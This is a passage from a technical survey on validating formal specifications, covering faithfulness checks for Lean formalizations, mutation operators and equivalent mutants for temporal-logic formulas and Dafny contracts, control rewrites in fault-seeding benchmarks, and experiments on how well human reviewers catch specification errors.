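The 80.6% agreement for equivalence proving is lower than the 82% that a method would have scored by rejecting every candidate, since the experts rejected 199 of the 242. BEq+ missed 35 of the 43 faithful candidates and accepted 12 unfaithful ones. Han and colleagues attribute the wrong acceptances to BEq+ comparing only the final theorem and ignoring the definitions it relies on. The shadow method made three mistakes, all on correct candidates whose supporting definitions had different names from those in the reference.

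Equivalence proofs need an extra precaution when the statements are theorems. Any two provable statements imply each other, whatever they are about, because a prover can ignore the premise and prove the conclusion from scratch. Mohammad and Sheikh's definition of ε-faithfulness has the same problem. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by counting an implication only if its proof uses the premise. The problem is much smaller for temporal formulas and Dafny contracts, which are normally true of some systems and false of others.

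If the reference statement is wrong, a complete set of shadows characterizes the wrong theorem. Han and colleagues withdrew one topology problem because its reference statement contained an error, even though mathematicians had reviewed the benchmark. When they applied their method to an older benchmark, ProofNet, they left out the 31% of problems whose reference statements earlier researchers had found faulty.

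A correct reference can also be narrower than the requirement. In *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026), two model judges assessed 9,022 candidate formalizations. They agreed on 94.0% of verdicts when comparing a candidate with the reference, but on only 83.2% when comparing it with the natural-language source. One candidate correctly formalized the source sentence but failed to match the reference, which covered only a special case. Comparing two formulas therefore gives more repeatable verdicts, but it tests whether a candidate matches the reference rather than whether it is faithful to the source. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), annotators instead judged each output against the source, though they could consult a reference to help them understand the problem. They passed outputs that faithfully reproduced a gap in the source.

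### Asking experts

When no reference exists, human judgement is the obvious substitute. Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from university textbooks and had an AI agent translate them into Lean. Two language models graded the 198 translations that compiled. Both graded 131 as faithful, which left 67 rejections. Three reviewers examined these 67 blind. By majority vote, they confirmed 54 of the rejections (81%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 88%) and judged the other 13 translations faithful.

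The reviewers disagreed a lot, which the majority verdict does not show. One reviewer considered 22 of the 67 translations faithful, while the strictest accepted 8 of the 62 they scored. On a set of 69 rejected translations, most of them from this audit, pairs of reviewers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These cases were unusually hard because the models had already accepted the clearly good translations. On a random sample of another system's output, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases.

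One disputed statement was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean translation is false, even though it looks like a direct copy, because Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every condition but does not contain the identity. The reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, and the majority was right to reject it. However, Zhang and colleagues used Lean to show that the majority had accepted at least three other translations that were unfaithful, one of which had dropped a condition without which the statement is false.

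Zhang and colleagues also classified each rejection as a translation error, an error by the judge, or the result of a defective source statement. Two newer models made this classification for systems without a human audit. In a test against human labels, the models' review had found 47 of the 57 translations that the majority considered unfaithful.

| Translations from | Rejected | Translation errors | Judge errors | Defective statements | Judge error and defect |
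|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven earlier systems | 145 | 132 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 54 | 4 | 32 | 11 | 7 |

The base-rate effect again explains the difference between the rows. Benchmark defects also contribute to a larger share of rejections as translators improve, from 4% in the first row to a third in the second.

Zhang and colleagues list 18 defective statements among the 227. Nine are false as written, seven lost necessary context when they were copied from the textbook, and two use an undefined term. A faithful translation of a false statement is hard to define. One exercise, about two continuous functions from a space *X* to a space *Y*, places a necessary condition on *X* that belongs on *Y*. A literal translation is a false theorem, and a translation that moves the condition departs from the text. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, scored two essentially identical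 literal translations of this exercise 4 and 10 out of 10. For three other false statements, it gave literal translations 10 and rejected versions with the missing condition added. Neither verdict can be right until someone stipulates whether the formula should follow the statement's words or its evident intention.

### Running tests and computing outcomes

For software, a researcher can judge a specification by the behaviour it allows. Dai and colleagues had no reference specifications for their programming tasks, so they used input-output pairs. A specification had to admit the outputs of a correct program and reject wrong outputs from buggy variants. This method assumes that the reference program does what the user wanted and that the tests reach the cases where specifications differ. A specification got credit for rejecting a buggy program if it rejected at least one of that program's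 wrong outputs. Tests work poorly for requirements without a deadline. If a request may be granted at any later step, no finite run can prove a violation, because the grant could still come.

The programming task HumanEval/154 is to check whether a word, or any of its rotations, occurs inside another word. (The rotations of "abc" are "bca" and "cab".) The description doesn't specify the answer when the word to be rotated is empty. It could be true, because the empty word occurs inside every word, or false, because an empty word has no letters to rotate or find. The reference program returns true, so the benchmark's tests reject a specification that requires false, even though the description allows either answer.

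Dai and colleagues had a model write specifications for this task in several ways. Of 22 valid specifications in an ordinary logical language, the largest group of equivalent ones had 13 members and required true. The group that required false had only two. The researchers then generated two artificial languages, designed so that the model couldn't carry a formula's structure over from one to the other. In the first language, eight of ten specifications required false. In the second, all ten required true. The majority answer therefore depended on the notation, and strong agreement among the model's answers didn't show what the user wanted.

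A task with a computable outcome avoids some of these problems. In capture the flag, for example, the rules determine who wins, so a program can compute whether a robot that obeys a given specification is certain to win, and a reviewer's answer to the same question can be marked right or wrong. However, the task must have a clear criterion of success, and the specification is judged against that criterion instead of its author's intention, so a specification that guarantees a win could still permit behaviour that the author would hate.

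### Asking the author

Only the author can say which reading was intended, and only if they understand the question and have an answer. An author who had never thought about the empty word will decide on the spot. That decision is useful for the project, but it adds to the requirement and isn't evidence of what the requirement meant before.

The researcher also has to find the right question. Acar and Goldweber compute an "ambiguity residue", a formula that describes exactly the situations a set of candidate specifications leaves undecided. In the payment example, suppose that certificates plus a payment token certainly satisfy the rule, and that requests without credentials certainly violate it. The residue then covers services whose requests all carry some credentials but do not all have both the certificates and the token. The researcher can then ask an author about exactly those services.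 Because the residue depends on the candidates, nobody will ask about the empty word if every candidate treats it the same way.

A specification that serves as a rule to enforce only has to be sufficient, meaning that everything it allows is acceptable to the author. It doesn't have to capture the author's full intent. Acar and Goldweber tested their method of choosing such specifications on 20 cloud-security cases that experts had adjudicated. The method chose a sufficient specification every time, while a majority vote among the candidate specifications chose an insufficient one in a quarter of the cases. With only 20 cases, this result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 14%.

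### What a planted fault departs from

Fault seeding needs less ground truth than judging a newly written specification does. The experimenter treats the original formula as correct, and a solver can often prove that the altered formula is not equivalent to it. Such a proof shows that the altered formula is wrong by that standard, even if the original author intended something else.

The validator, however, is given the requirement but not the stipulation. Its verdicts are fair evidence only if the original formula is an acceptable reading of the requirement and the altered one is not. Proving that the two formulas differ doesn't establish this. In the request example, changing "next" to "later" produces a different formula that is an equally acceptable reading.

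Experimenters can meet the condition by removing or rewriting ambiguous requirements, as Saha and colleagues did, but the requirements that remain may be easier than typical ones. Saha and colleagues had four models formalize the sentences of an established benchmark, which average 9 words, and sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273. All four models produced equivalent formulas for 87% of the benchmark sentences but only 25% of the legal sections. A detection rate measured on short, clear sentences is therefore weak evidence of the rate for a document like the driving law.

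The experiment also cannot measure whether the requirement expresses what its author wanted. In Clover's class C3, the requirement and the contract lack the same condition, so they agree. If the author wanted that condition but didn't write it down, the mistake is in the requirement, and the experiment still counts a validator's acceptance as correct. A detection rate measures only how often a validator detects departures from a stipulated meaning.

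## Making faulty specifications and harmless rewrites

A fault-seeding experiment needs altered specifications that are definitely faulty, and others that look altered but still mean the same thing. Take the requirement "every request is eventually granted" and the formula

G(r → F g),

where *r* holds at any step with a request and *g* at any step with a grant. Since F means "now or at some later step", an immediate grant counts.

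### One formula and its mutants

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) represents a behaviour as a list of sets, one for each step, with the last set repeating forever. In that notation, {r}{g}{ } is a request, then a grant, then nothing after that, and it satisfies the formula. Each behaviour in the next table satisfies either the original formula or an altered version, but not both.

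| Altered formula | Meaning | Separating behaviour | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G F g | Grants never stop coming | { } | true | false |
| G(r → X F g) | Every request gets a grant at a later step | {r, g}{ } | true | false |
| F r → F g | If there is ever a request, there is a grant at some time | {g}{r}{ } | false | true |
| ¬F(r ∧ G ¬g) | No request goes without a grant for ever | none exists | | |

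The first two mutants are stronger than the original. G F g would reject a system that issues no grants because it receives no requests, and G(r → X F g) would reject one that issues a grant only in the same step as the request. The third is weaker, and would accept a system that issues one grant at start-up and then ignores every request. Swapping the letters gives G(g → F r), which is neither stronger nor weaker, since it accepts {r}{ }, which the original rejects, and rejects {g}{ }, which the original accepts.

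The last formula is an equivalent mutant. "Never" means "always not", so the formula becomes G ¬(r ∧ G ¬g). A conjunction is false when either part is false, so this becomes G(¬r ∨ ¬G ¬g). "Not always without a grant" means "eventually a grant", which gives G(r → F g).

For formulas of this kind, a solver can separate real faults from harmless rewrites by searching for a behaviour that satisfies exactly one of the two formulas. If it finds one, the fault is real. If it proves that none exists, the formulas are equivalent.

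Whether a changed specification is equivalent to the original can depend on assumptions about the system. For example, G(r → F g) is equivalent to G F g if requests never stop coming, and to G(r → X F g) if the hardware can't issue a grant in the same step as a request. If the experimenter leaves such an assumption out of the equivalence check but the validator can read it in the accompanying documents, the experimenter will mark a correct acceptance as a missed fault.

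### Mutation operators

Black, Okun and Yesha, in *Mutation Operators for Specifications* (2000), apply fixed rules to almost the same formula, "whenever there is a request, the state will eventually become busy". They wanted mutants for generating software tests, but the rules work equally well for testing validators. Each rule should model a fault that somebody might introduce, and should make one simple change that keeps the syntax valid. The next table combines their rules with rules from more recent work.

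| Family | Typical change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers and temporal operators | "for all" becomes "there exists", or "always" becomes "eventually" | F(r → F g), which is true if even one step has no request |
| Connectives | "implies" becomes "and" | G(r ∧ F g), which requires a request at every step |
| Names | one variable or function replaces another | G(g → F r) |
| Constants | a number, exponent or index range moves | a sum stops at *k* − 1 instead of *k* |
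| Strictness | "less than" becomes "at most" | pressure < 100 becomes pressure ≤ 100 |
| Conditions | the rule drops a condition or adds one | G F g, which drops the condition *r* |
| Scope | brackets move | G r → F g, which applies only if there is a request at every step |
| Types | a variable ranges over a different kind of number | Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers |

One can often predict whether a change will strengthen or weaken a formula. In "if *r* then F g", making the condition easier to meet makes the rule apply more often, so the formula is harder to satisfy. Making the consequence easier to meet makes the formula easier to satisfy. Dropping *r* therefore strengthens the specification, while dropping part of a postcondition weakens it.

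One-step rules can't produce every plausible mistake. Getting F r → F g takes two changes, removing "always" and adding "eventually" before the request. A person could easily write it while thinking "if there's a request, there'll be a grant".

Mutation rules also produce a lot of repetition. One of Black and colleagues' rules replaces a condition with a constant, true or false. Applied to the request formula, it gives four mutants. One of them, G(true → F g), is G F g again. Two others are true of every system, and the fourth forbids requests altogether. Black and colleagues generated 2,533 mutants on three small models (a cruise control, a safety injection system and a processor's stack). After they removed the mutants that were true of the model and all but one of each group of duplicates, 283 remained. A raw count of mutants can therefore greatly overstate how many different faults an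 experiment contains. The 11% that remained is not an estimate of how many mutants are real faults, though, because the mutants that were true of the model may not be equivalent to the original in general.

The mix of rules also matters, because an overall detection rate is an average weighted by how often each kind of fault occurs. Amster and colleagues took competition problems that already had formal statements in Lean and in two other proof assistants, Isabelle and Rocq. They made faulty versions using four rules: negate the theorem, move a number, change the strictness of an inequality, or replace "for all" with "there exists". They applied the number and inequality rules only in Lean, because those rules choose their target by position and would have changed different things in the three languages, whose statements had been written independently. For 63% of the problems that Lean and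 Isabelle share, the two statements contain different numbers of numerals. As a result of this restriction, negations make up 92% of the faulty statements in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq, and Amster and colleagues acknowledge that these are the easiest faults in the benchmark to catch. Suppose a validator catches 99% of negations and 60% of everything else. It would score 96% on a set with the Isabelle mix, but about 80% if negations were half of the set.

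### Fixed rules or faults written by a model

Faults made by fixed rules are easy to reproduce, and one can often argue from the rule that a fault is real, but the faults are formulaic. One way to make them less formulaic is to derive the rules from mistakes people have made. Amaral and colleagues searched the histories of 112 Dafny projects for messages containing words such as "fix" or "correct". They examined 1,475 changes, judged 148 usable, and derived ten new operators, such as swapping two arguments of the same type. They ignored repairs to specifications because they wanted to mutate programs, but people can swap arguments in a contract too. Another source of faults is a concept inventory, a multiple-choice test in which each wrong answer corresponds to a known misconception. For example, a child who reads × as a plus sign will answer 7 to 4 × 3. Greenman and colleagues are working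 towards such an inventory for temporal logic, and its wrong answers could serve as planted faults.

The alternative is to have a language model write the faults. A model can tailor a change to the statement and alter several places at once, but the result may contain a different fault from the one intended, or no fault.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on the same 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning. They introduced faults into the English and then had models translate it into Lean. A faithful translation of a false step should be false, so they could detect an unfaithful translation by proving it. Their fixed rules changed a number or an operator where possible, and otherwise inserted or removed a "not". Sometimes the altered step was still true, as when "17 is odd" became "13 is odd". Three other models judged 97.8% of the model-written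 faults effective. Human annotators agreed with one of those models on 95.9% of a 219-item sample, and most disagreements were over changes that the model had wrongly called ineffective.

The choice made little difference to the results. Across four specialized translators, the share of items with each outcome differed by 2.5 percentage points on average, and the ranking of the translators stayed the same. The exception was Goedel, the strongest of the four, whose false steps turned into provable theorems 9 to 11 percentage points more often on three harder sets of problems when the errors came from fixed rules. Cornish and colleagues think formulaic errors are easier for a strong translator to notice and silently repair. Harmless edits like the one about 13 would have the same effect on the figures, but they are probably not the main cause, because the figure for another translator, Kimina,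 shifted by only about one point.

### How FormalRx makes its faults

The largest collection of model-written faults comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALRX*. They began with 17,825 pairs of English and Lean statements, which they assumed were correct. More than half came from the documentation of Lean's mathematical library and the rest from existing benchmarks. They left out two popular benchmarks, MiniF2F and ProofNet, because other researchers had found many mismatches in them.

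They also read about 2,000 mismatched pairs, some written by people and some by models, and sorted the errors into 28 categories. Fifteen concern the mathematical content, such as a wrong quantifier, a wrong function, or a bound where the text asks for a maximum. Eleven concern conditions and ranges, and two are specific to how Lean evaluates expressions. When an error fits more than one category, they use a priority order, in which "wrong connective" comes before the vaguer "wrong conclusion".

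The pipeline then had three stages:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 read each correct pair, decided which categories could apply, and wrote one faulty Lean statement for each. This produced 70,832 statements, or about four per pair.
2. Lean tried to compile them, and 56,673 (80%) succeeded. Many of the failures had nothing to do with the planted fault, but came from outdated syntax or from clashes with the library.
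3. A second call to Claude Sonnet 4 compared each faulty statement with its original and assigned the category again. Wang and colleagues kept the 52,521 statements that received a stable and unambiguous label.

In one case, the model changed "*n* is a prime power if and only if it has this form" to a one-way implication and classified the change as a wrong conclusion. The second call reclassified it as a wrong connective.

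Experts checked samples from both of the model's tasks. In the first, the model had to choose a suitable category and plant the fault successfully, and the experts approved 188 of 240 outputs (78%). In the second, relabelling, they approved 207 of 240 (86%). A separate spot check of 200 statements found that 196 had the right category. These checks support the labels for kinds of error fairly well, but no stage proves that a faulty statement differs in meaning from its original. Because one model did both tasks, it could also misread a statement the same way in each, and neither step would reveal the mistake.

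Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on four fifths of this material and tested it on a tenth, which contained 5,251 faulty statements and 1,779 correct ones. The detection rates and F1 scores in the next table are theirs, except in the last row. The other figures are calculated from their published results. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flagged statements that are actually faulty.

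| Validator | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Macro recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalRx-8B | 83.6% | 18.0% | 82.8% | 0.881 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 81.0% | 0.880 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.8% | 96.9% | 51.5% | 0.858 |
| Rejecting everything | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 0.855 |

F1 hardly distinguishes these validators, because three quarters of the test items are faulty. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected nearly everything and still came within 0.03 of the best F1 score. The trained model's main advantage is in diagnosis. It named the right category for 64% of the items, against 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also located the error in 75% and gave an acceptable correction in 73%.

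Even this result needs some caution because Wang and colleagues shuffled all the statements together before dividing them into training and test sets. As a result, about 80% of the faulty test statements have their correct original in the training set. A model could do well by comparing these statements with memorized originals, which would not help with a new specification. Keeping all versions of a statement in the same set would have prevented this.

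FormalRx also repeated the training with faults from six fixed rules, such as changing a constant or negating an equality. The resulting detector caught only 5% of the model-written faults. This is compatible with the small differences that Cornish and colleagues found, because the systems they tested had trained on neither kind of fault. A detector trained only on a few formulaic errors learns to look for those. So the FormalRx result is a good argument against training on fixed rules alone, but weaker evidence against testing with them.

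### Finding equivalent mutants

An equivalent mutant in the faulty pile counts as a missed fault whenever a validator correctly accepts it. Let *q* be the share of supposedly faulty items that are really equivalent. A validator with detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F* on edited but faithful items will then appear to have a detection rate of

(1 − *q*)*D* + *qF*.

If *q* is 10%, a perfect validator appears to catch only 90% of faults. The error can also change how validators rank. Suppose one validator has a *D* of 90% and an *F* of 5%, and another has a *D* of 88% and an *F* of 40%. Their apparent detection rates are 81.5% and 83.2%. The worse validator scores higher because its false alarms on equivalent mutants are counted as detections.

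Mutants that keep the original meaning are easy to create by accident. Every even number greater than 2 is also greater than 3, so changing "an even number greater than 2" to "an even number greater than 3" leaves the meaning the same. Replacing "an even number greater than 3" with "an even number of at least 3" also changes nothing. Amster and colleagues acknowledge that their rules for changing constants and strictness may occasionally preserve the meaning, and that their only basis for calling a statement faulty was that the rule was intended to make it so. Those two rules produced 343 of their 665 faulty Lean statements.

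The most direct way to screen a mutant is to find an example that separates it from the original. For a temporal formula, this is a behaviour like those in the first table. For a Dafny contract, it is an input and output that one version allows and the other forbids. Where examples are hard to find, a prover may be able to show by general reasoning that the two versions aren't equivalent. Either search can take a lot of computing time. *Mutation-driven Test Case Generation Using Short-lived Concurrent Mutants* (2016) reports that an earlier version of one test generator used 60% of its computing time checking equivalent mutants. A failed search doesn't establish whether a mutant is equivalent, so undecided mutants have to be discarded. This can remove real faults, and the ones that a tool can't separate from the original may well be the subtle ones.

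Reasoning about the rule that generates mutants takes less work than checking them one at a time. A statement is never equivalent to its negation, so every negated formula is a real fault. *FORMT* (2010) describes a set of rules for logical specifications that aim to yield only non-equivalent mutants in this way. The same reasoning can eliminate useless rules. Of the 97 operators from other programming languages that Amaral and colleagues could apply to Dafny, seven always produce equivalent mutants. One of these makes a field shared between all objects of a class. Dafny allows only constants to be shared, so the program behaves exactly as before.

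Replacing "for all" with "there exists" usually weakens a statement, but not always. If the statement ranges over only one object, the two versions are equivalent. If it ranges over none, the "for all" version is true and the "there exists" version is false, so the change strengthens the statement.

Faults are harder to certify in theorems because any two true theorems are logically equivalent, as with reference formalizations. Every weakening of a true theorem is also true, so it cannot be certified as a fault by proving that it is not equivalent to the original, even though a reader can see that it omits part of the text.

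A FormalRx example shows the problem without any weakening. The English problem asks for the smallest *n* such that every *n*-element subset of {1, 2, …, 50} contains the sides of a right triangle, and the answer is 42. The planted fault shortens the set to {1, 2, …, 49}. The answer is still 42, although it may differ according to Wang and colleagues' annotation. Removing 5, 8, 9, 16, 20, 24, 35 and 36 from the shorter set leaves 41 numbers with no such triangle, so *n* must be at least 42, and 42 is enough because any 42 numbers from the shorter set also belong to the longer one. The faulty theorem is true and gives the right answer, and a prover can show that it is equivalent to the original. It is still unfaithful, because it describes the wrong set. So for theorems, an experimenter has to judge some planted faults by comparing the content of the two statements rather than relying on a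 prover.

### Control rewrites

In a simple fault-seeding experiment, the faulty specifications have all been edited and the faithful ones are all originals. A validator could then get a perfect score by recognizing edited text, without checking any specification against its requirement. A model may recognize an edit because it remembers the original wording from a public benchmark, or because the edit may have left traces, such as a number that looks out of place.

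Control rewrites address this. The experimenter edits some faithful specifications without changing their meaning and keeps the label "faithful". For example, the request formula can be rewritten as ¬F(r ∧ G ¬g). This is an equivalent mutant like those in the previous section, except that the experimenter knows it is equivalent.

Across their four languages, Amster and colleagues made 1,029 controls, which are 56% of their faithful items. For theorems they used five rules:

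- adding "and true"
- adding "or false"
- adding a double negation
- turning "for all" into "there is no exception"
- swapping the two sides of an "if and only if"

In Lean, each item needed a proof that the old and new statements are equivalent, and it was dropped if a fixed list of proof methods failed to find one. In Isabelle and Rocq, rewrites were accepted because each rule is valid for every statement. The Lean check also catches a script that misplaces a bracket in one particular theorem, but it depends on a prover finding the proof. A very powerful prover would be unsuitable for this check because it might prove both theorems separately, which would make them count as equivalent even if the rewrite had changed the meaning. A short list of simple proof methods is unlikely to solve a competition problem, so when it proves the equivalence, the equivalence probably follows from the rewrite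 itself.

For Dafny, Amster and colleagues kept a rewritten contract only if the verifier could prove its postcondition equivalent to the original one under the contract's preconditions. This produced 118 controls for 45 of the 62 programs in their set. Such a proof can be vacuous. Suppose a contract's preconditions require *x* to be both positive and negative. No input meets them, so the verifier can prove that "the result is *x*" and "the result is *x* + 1" are equivalent. A changed contract would then enter the benchmark labelled "faithful". They therefore also used Dafny to try to prove the postcondition *false*, and discarded any candidate for which it succeeded. This removes contracts with contradictory preconditions and those whose postcondition can never be met. For temporal specifications, the corresponding precaution is to check that at least one behaviour satisfies the assumptions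 before checking whether two formulas agree under them.

Controls reduce the reward for spotting edits but don't necessarily eliminate it. In Amster and colleagues' benchmark, 825 of the 1,854 faithful items are unedited. A validator that simply rejected every edited item would catch all the faults and accept 44% of the faithful items. Its macro recall would be 72%, compared with 50% if every faithful item were a rewrite. It therefore makes sense to report false alarms on originals and on controls separately.

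The style of the edits can also give the answer away. A validator might learn that an added "and true" is harmless and a moved number is not. An experimenter can prevent this by applying the same rewrites to the faulty formulas:

| | Plain | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | G(r → F g) | ¬F(r ∧ G ¬g) |
| Faulty | G(r → X F g) | ¬F(r ∧ X G ¬g) |

Here the unfamiliar form doesn't reveal the label, so the validator has to work out what the formula means. If some of the faults are in the English requirements, as in Clover's class C1, the requirements need harmless rewrites too. Amster and colleagues rewrote only the formal specifications, so in their Dafny set an edited requirement always indicates a fault. Adding harmless paraphrases would fix that, but no prover can certify that two English sentences mean the same thing.

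### Faults that editing cannot easily produce

All these methods start from a correct specification and change its text, so they are poorly suited to faults that don't appear in the text.

Deleting a clause from a formula does not reproduce the fault of a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as a ban on granting the same resource to two users at once. With an unwritten requirement, the English sentence and the formula agree, as in Clover's class C3, but after a deletion the matching words remain in the English for a validator to find. Black and colleagues make a similar point about programs. When a programmer has left out a whole case, the code contains no evidence of the omission, so people who study only the code will rarely notice it.

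A specification can also be faulty because its author misunderstands the environment. The author may assume that users keep a request active until they receive a grant, when in fact they give up after a second, or that a grant always reaches the user, when the connection sometimes loses it. In both cases, G(r → F g) may translate the requirement correctly, so a validator would need to know about the environment to find the mistake.

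A predicate can also be wrongly defined. Suppose *g* should mean that a user has received access, but its definition only tests whether the system has sent a message. The formula still looks correct. An operator can plant such a fault if the definition is part of the specification, and FormalRx has a category for errors in supporting definitions. But none of the programs in CloverBench declares a helper function or a predicate, so a benchmark built from their contracts can't include this kind of fault. In larger systems, the definition may be in another file or in the wiring of a sensor.

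## What human reviewers catch and miss

Most developers validate a specification by reading it, so human reviewers are the obvious validators to test first, but researchers have seldom tested them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that said people can interpret formal specifications. None reported an experiment in which anyone other than the authors interpreted the specifications.

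### A game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran such an experiment with 62 adults. Most were volunteers from the general public, and others came from formal-methods research groups. They used a grid game in which blue robots must reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red robots. Each case had a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". For example, G[0,20](*x* < 5) means that a robot stays left of column 5 from step 0 to step 20.

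Participants had to decide whether the specification guaranteed a win for blue. There were three possible answers:

- It is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

After practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60 and rated their confidence in each answer. Some specifications appeared as raw formulas, some as structured English with one condition per line, and some as decision trees.

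On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%, and answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

Participants were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, with an effect size of 0.82, but wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed a loss, with an effect size of −1.12. (These are values of Cohen's *d*, which here expresses the gap between right and wrong answers in standard deviations. It is a different measure from *d*′.) The second result is not necessarily worse than chance, since random guessing among three options is wrong two thirds of the time, but guessing would produce the same error rate on both kinds of specification. Siu and colleagues conclude that participants had an affirmation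 bias, a tendency to accept whatever specification they saw. They suggest that participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan, although a specification is valid only if every plan wins.

Participants got no credit for rejecting a bad specification if they gave the wrong one of the two reasons, so the 45% may understate how often they reached the right verdict.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, even though participants preferred the English version. This counts against the simplest explanation of the low scores, that people couldn't read the symbols. The length and nesting of the specifications, which had between 17 and 49 symbols, made no significant difference either. Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right (effect size 0.09), so confidence was a poor guide to correctness.

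Participants had no written requirement to compare with the specification. They had to work out what the robots could do from a particular starting position, so a wrong answer could come from misreading the formula or from misjudging the game. The definition of "valid" also ignores specifications that are too strong. A specification that ruled out nearly all the good plans would still count as valid if the few that remained were all winning ones, whereas a reviewer with a written requirement should reject it. The experiment is good evidence that people overlook bad behaviour that a specification permits, but the 45% figure is a poor guide to how many planted faults they would catch.

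### Making reviewers produce examples

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried a remedy in a follow-up also titled *STL*. They gave 55 people ten specifications each for a similar game and offered only two answers, valid and invalid. A control group simply judged the specifications. Before answering, two other groups had to draw plans for the robot that the specification allowed, either three winning plans to answer "valid" or one losing plan to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any plan that broke the specification.

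The control group scored 62%, the group without the software check 66%, and the group with it 67%. These differences were not significant, but drawing the plans roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so the overall accuracy of 65% is not clear evidence of improvement on the earlier 45%.

Drawing plans might not help much because, although one losing plan settles the question, three winning plans prove nothing about the plans the reviewer never thought of. Hurley and colleagues think the exercise may have focused people on a narrow set of possibilities. One participant found a better approach by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and then looking for ways the specification would let it.

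Many participants also drew plans that violated the specification, including 34% of the plans in the group without the software check. When the specification was invalid, people who gave the right answer were less likely than the others to have drawn a plan that satisfied it. Some correct rejections were therefore based on a losing plan that the specification ruled out. An experiment that records only verdicts would count these as detected faults. Asking reviewers to identify the fault, or to describe a behaviour that shows it, would distinguish them from real detections.

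Giving people ready-made examples doesn't reliably help either. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* (2016) reports a series of experiments with online workers on "minimal" counterexamples, which contain only what is needed to show the problem. These counterexamples helped in some cases and did harm in others.

### Misreadings that authors and reviewers share

Greenman and colleagues studied how people understand linear temporal logic to find out why they misjudge formulas. In the first round, 90 students wrote questions for one another, which exposed the topics that caused disagreement. In three further rounds, participants answered selected questions in which they translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, or decided whether a given behaviour satisfied a formula. The next table gives the share of wrong translations.

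| Participants | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met the logic before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students explaining their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Reading formulas was easier than writing them, but even the researchers misread about one in seven. Questions about particular behaviours were easier still. Greenman and colleagues found evidence of a misconception in about one in eight of the 57 students' answers to these questions.

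Some of the misreadings would hide specific faults from a reviewer. The formula *x* U *y* ("*x* until *y*") requires *x* to hold until *y* does, and also requires *y* to happen eventually. Half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who reasoned aloud, at some point overlooked the second condition when they translated formulas. Suppose an alarm must keep sounding until someone resets it, or forever if nobody does. A reviewer with this misconception would accept the formula "alarm U reset", which is too strong because it forbids the case where nobody resets the alarm.

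Reviewers also commonly read an "always" into a formula that lacks one. The formula G(r → F g) concerns requests at every step, but without the G, r → F g concerns only a request at the first step. Several participants, including researchers, read formulas of the second kind as if they applied at every step. Leaving out an "always" was also the most common mistake when people translated into formulas. If an author omits the G because it seems implied, a reviewer may therefore make the same assumption and miss the error.

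In a third example, the formula G(Red → (X ¬Red ∧ X X Red)) means that whenever a red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after. Several participants translated this as "the light blinks forever". They overlooked that the formula also holds if the light never comes on. Greenman and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, and suggest that people might have avoided the mistake if they had also been asked for one behaviour that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

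Learners writing in Alloy, a language for describing software designs, often make similar mistakes. In *Right or Wrong*, Jovanovic and Sullivan (2024) analysed 93,283 formulas that learners had submitted to a teaching website, which compares each one with a hidden correct answer. About 25% were correct, 45% were well formed but had the wrong meaning, and the rest were not well formed. (Learners often submitted several attempts at one exercise, so these are not error rates per person.) One exercise required that protected files never be in the trash, but a learner left out "always", so the formula constrained only the first step. Across all the exercises, 12,459 submissions were too weak, but they had only 1,225 distinct meanings. If reviewers have had the same training as specification authors, they may well miss the same mistakes.

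Older experiments used Z, a specification notation based on logic and set theory. Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, tested whether people carry the biases of everyday reasoning over to formal expressions. *Seven lesser known myths of formal methods* describes the project's first experiment, which covered reading, writing, understanding, translating and reasoning. Vinter found that people's reasoning varied with their experience, the subject matter, and whether the terms were positive or negated. In describing this work, Siu and colleagues single out matching bias, in which people treat a case as relevant because it uses the same words as the rule. For example, an open door with the alarm *on* breaks the rule "if the door is open, the alarm is off", but a reader who looks only for the words in the rule may never consider that case.

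Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, gave multiple-choice questions about short Z specifications to 25 students near the end of a course on the notation. The students answered 89% correctly on the meaning of symbols, 79% on implications, and 63% on operations whose definitions don't cover every situation. On implication questions, they got 83% right for a single "if ... then" but 66% when one implication contained another. The low score on incomplete operations matters for validation because omitting a case is a common way for a specification to be too weak.

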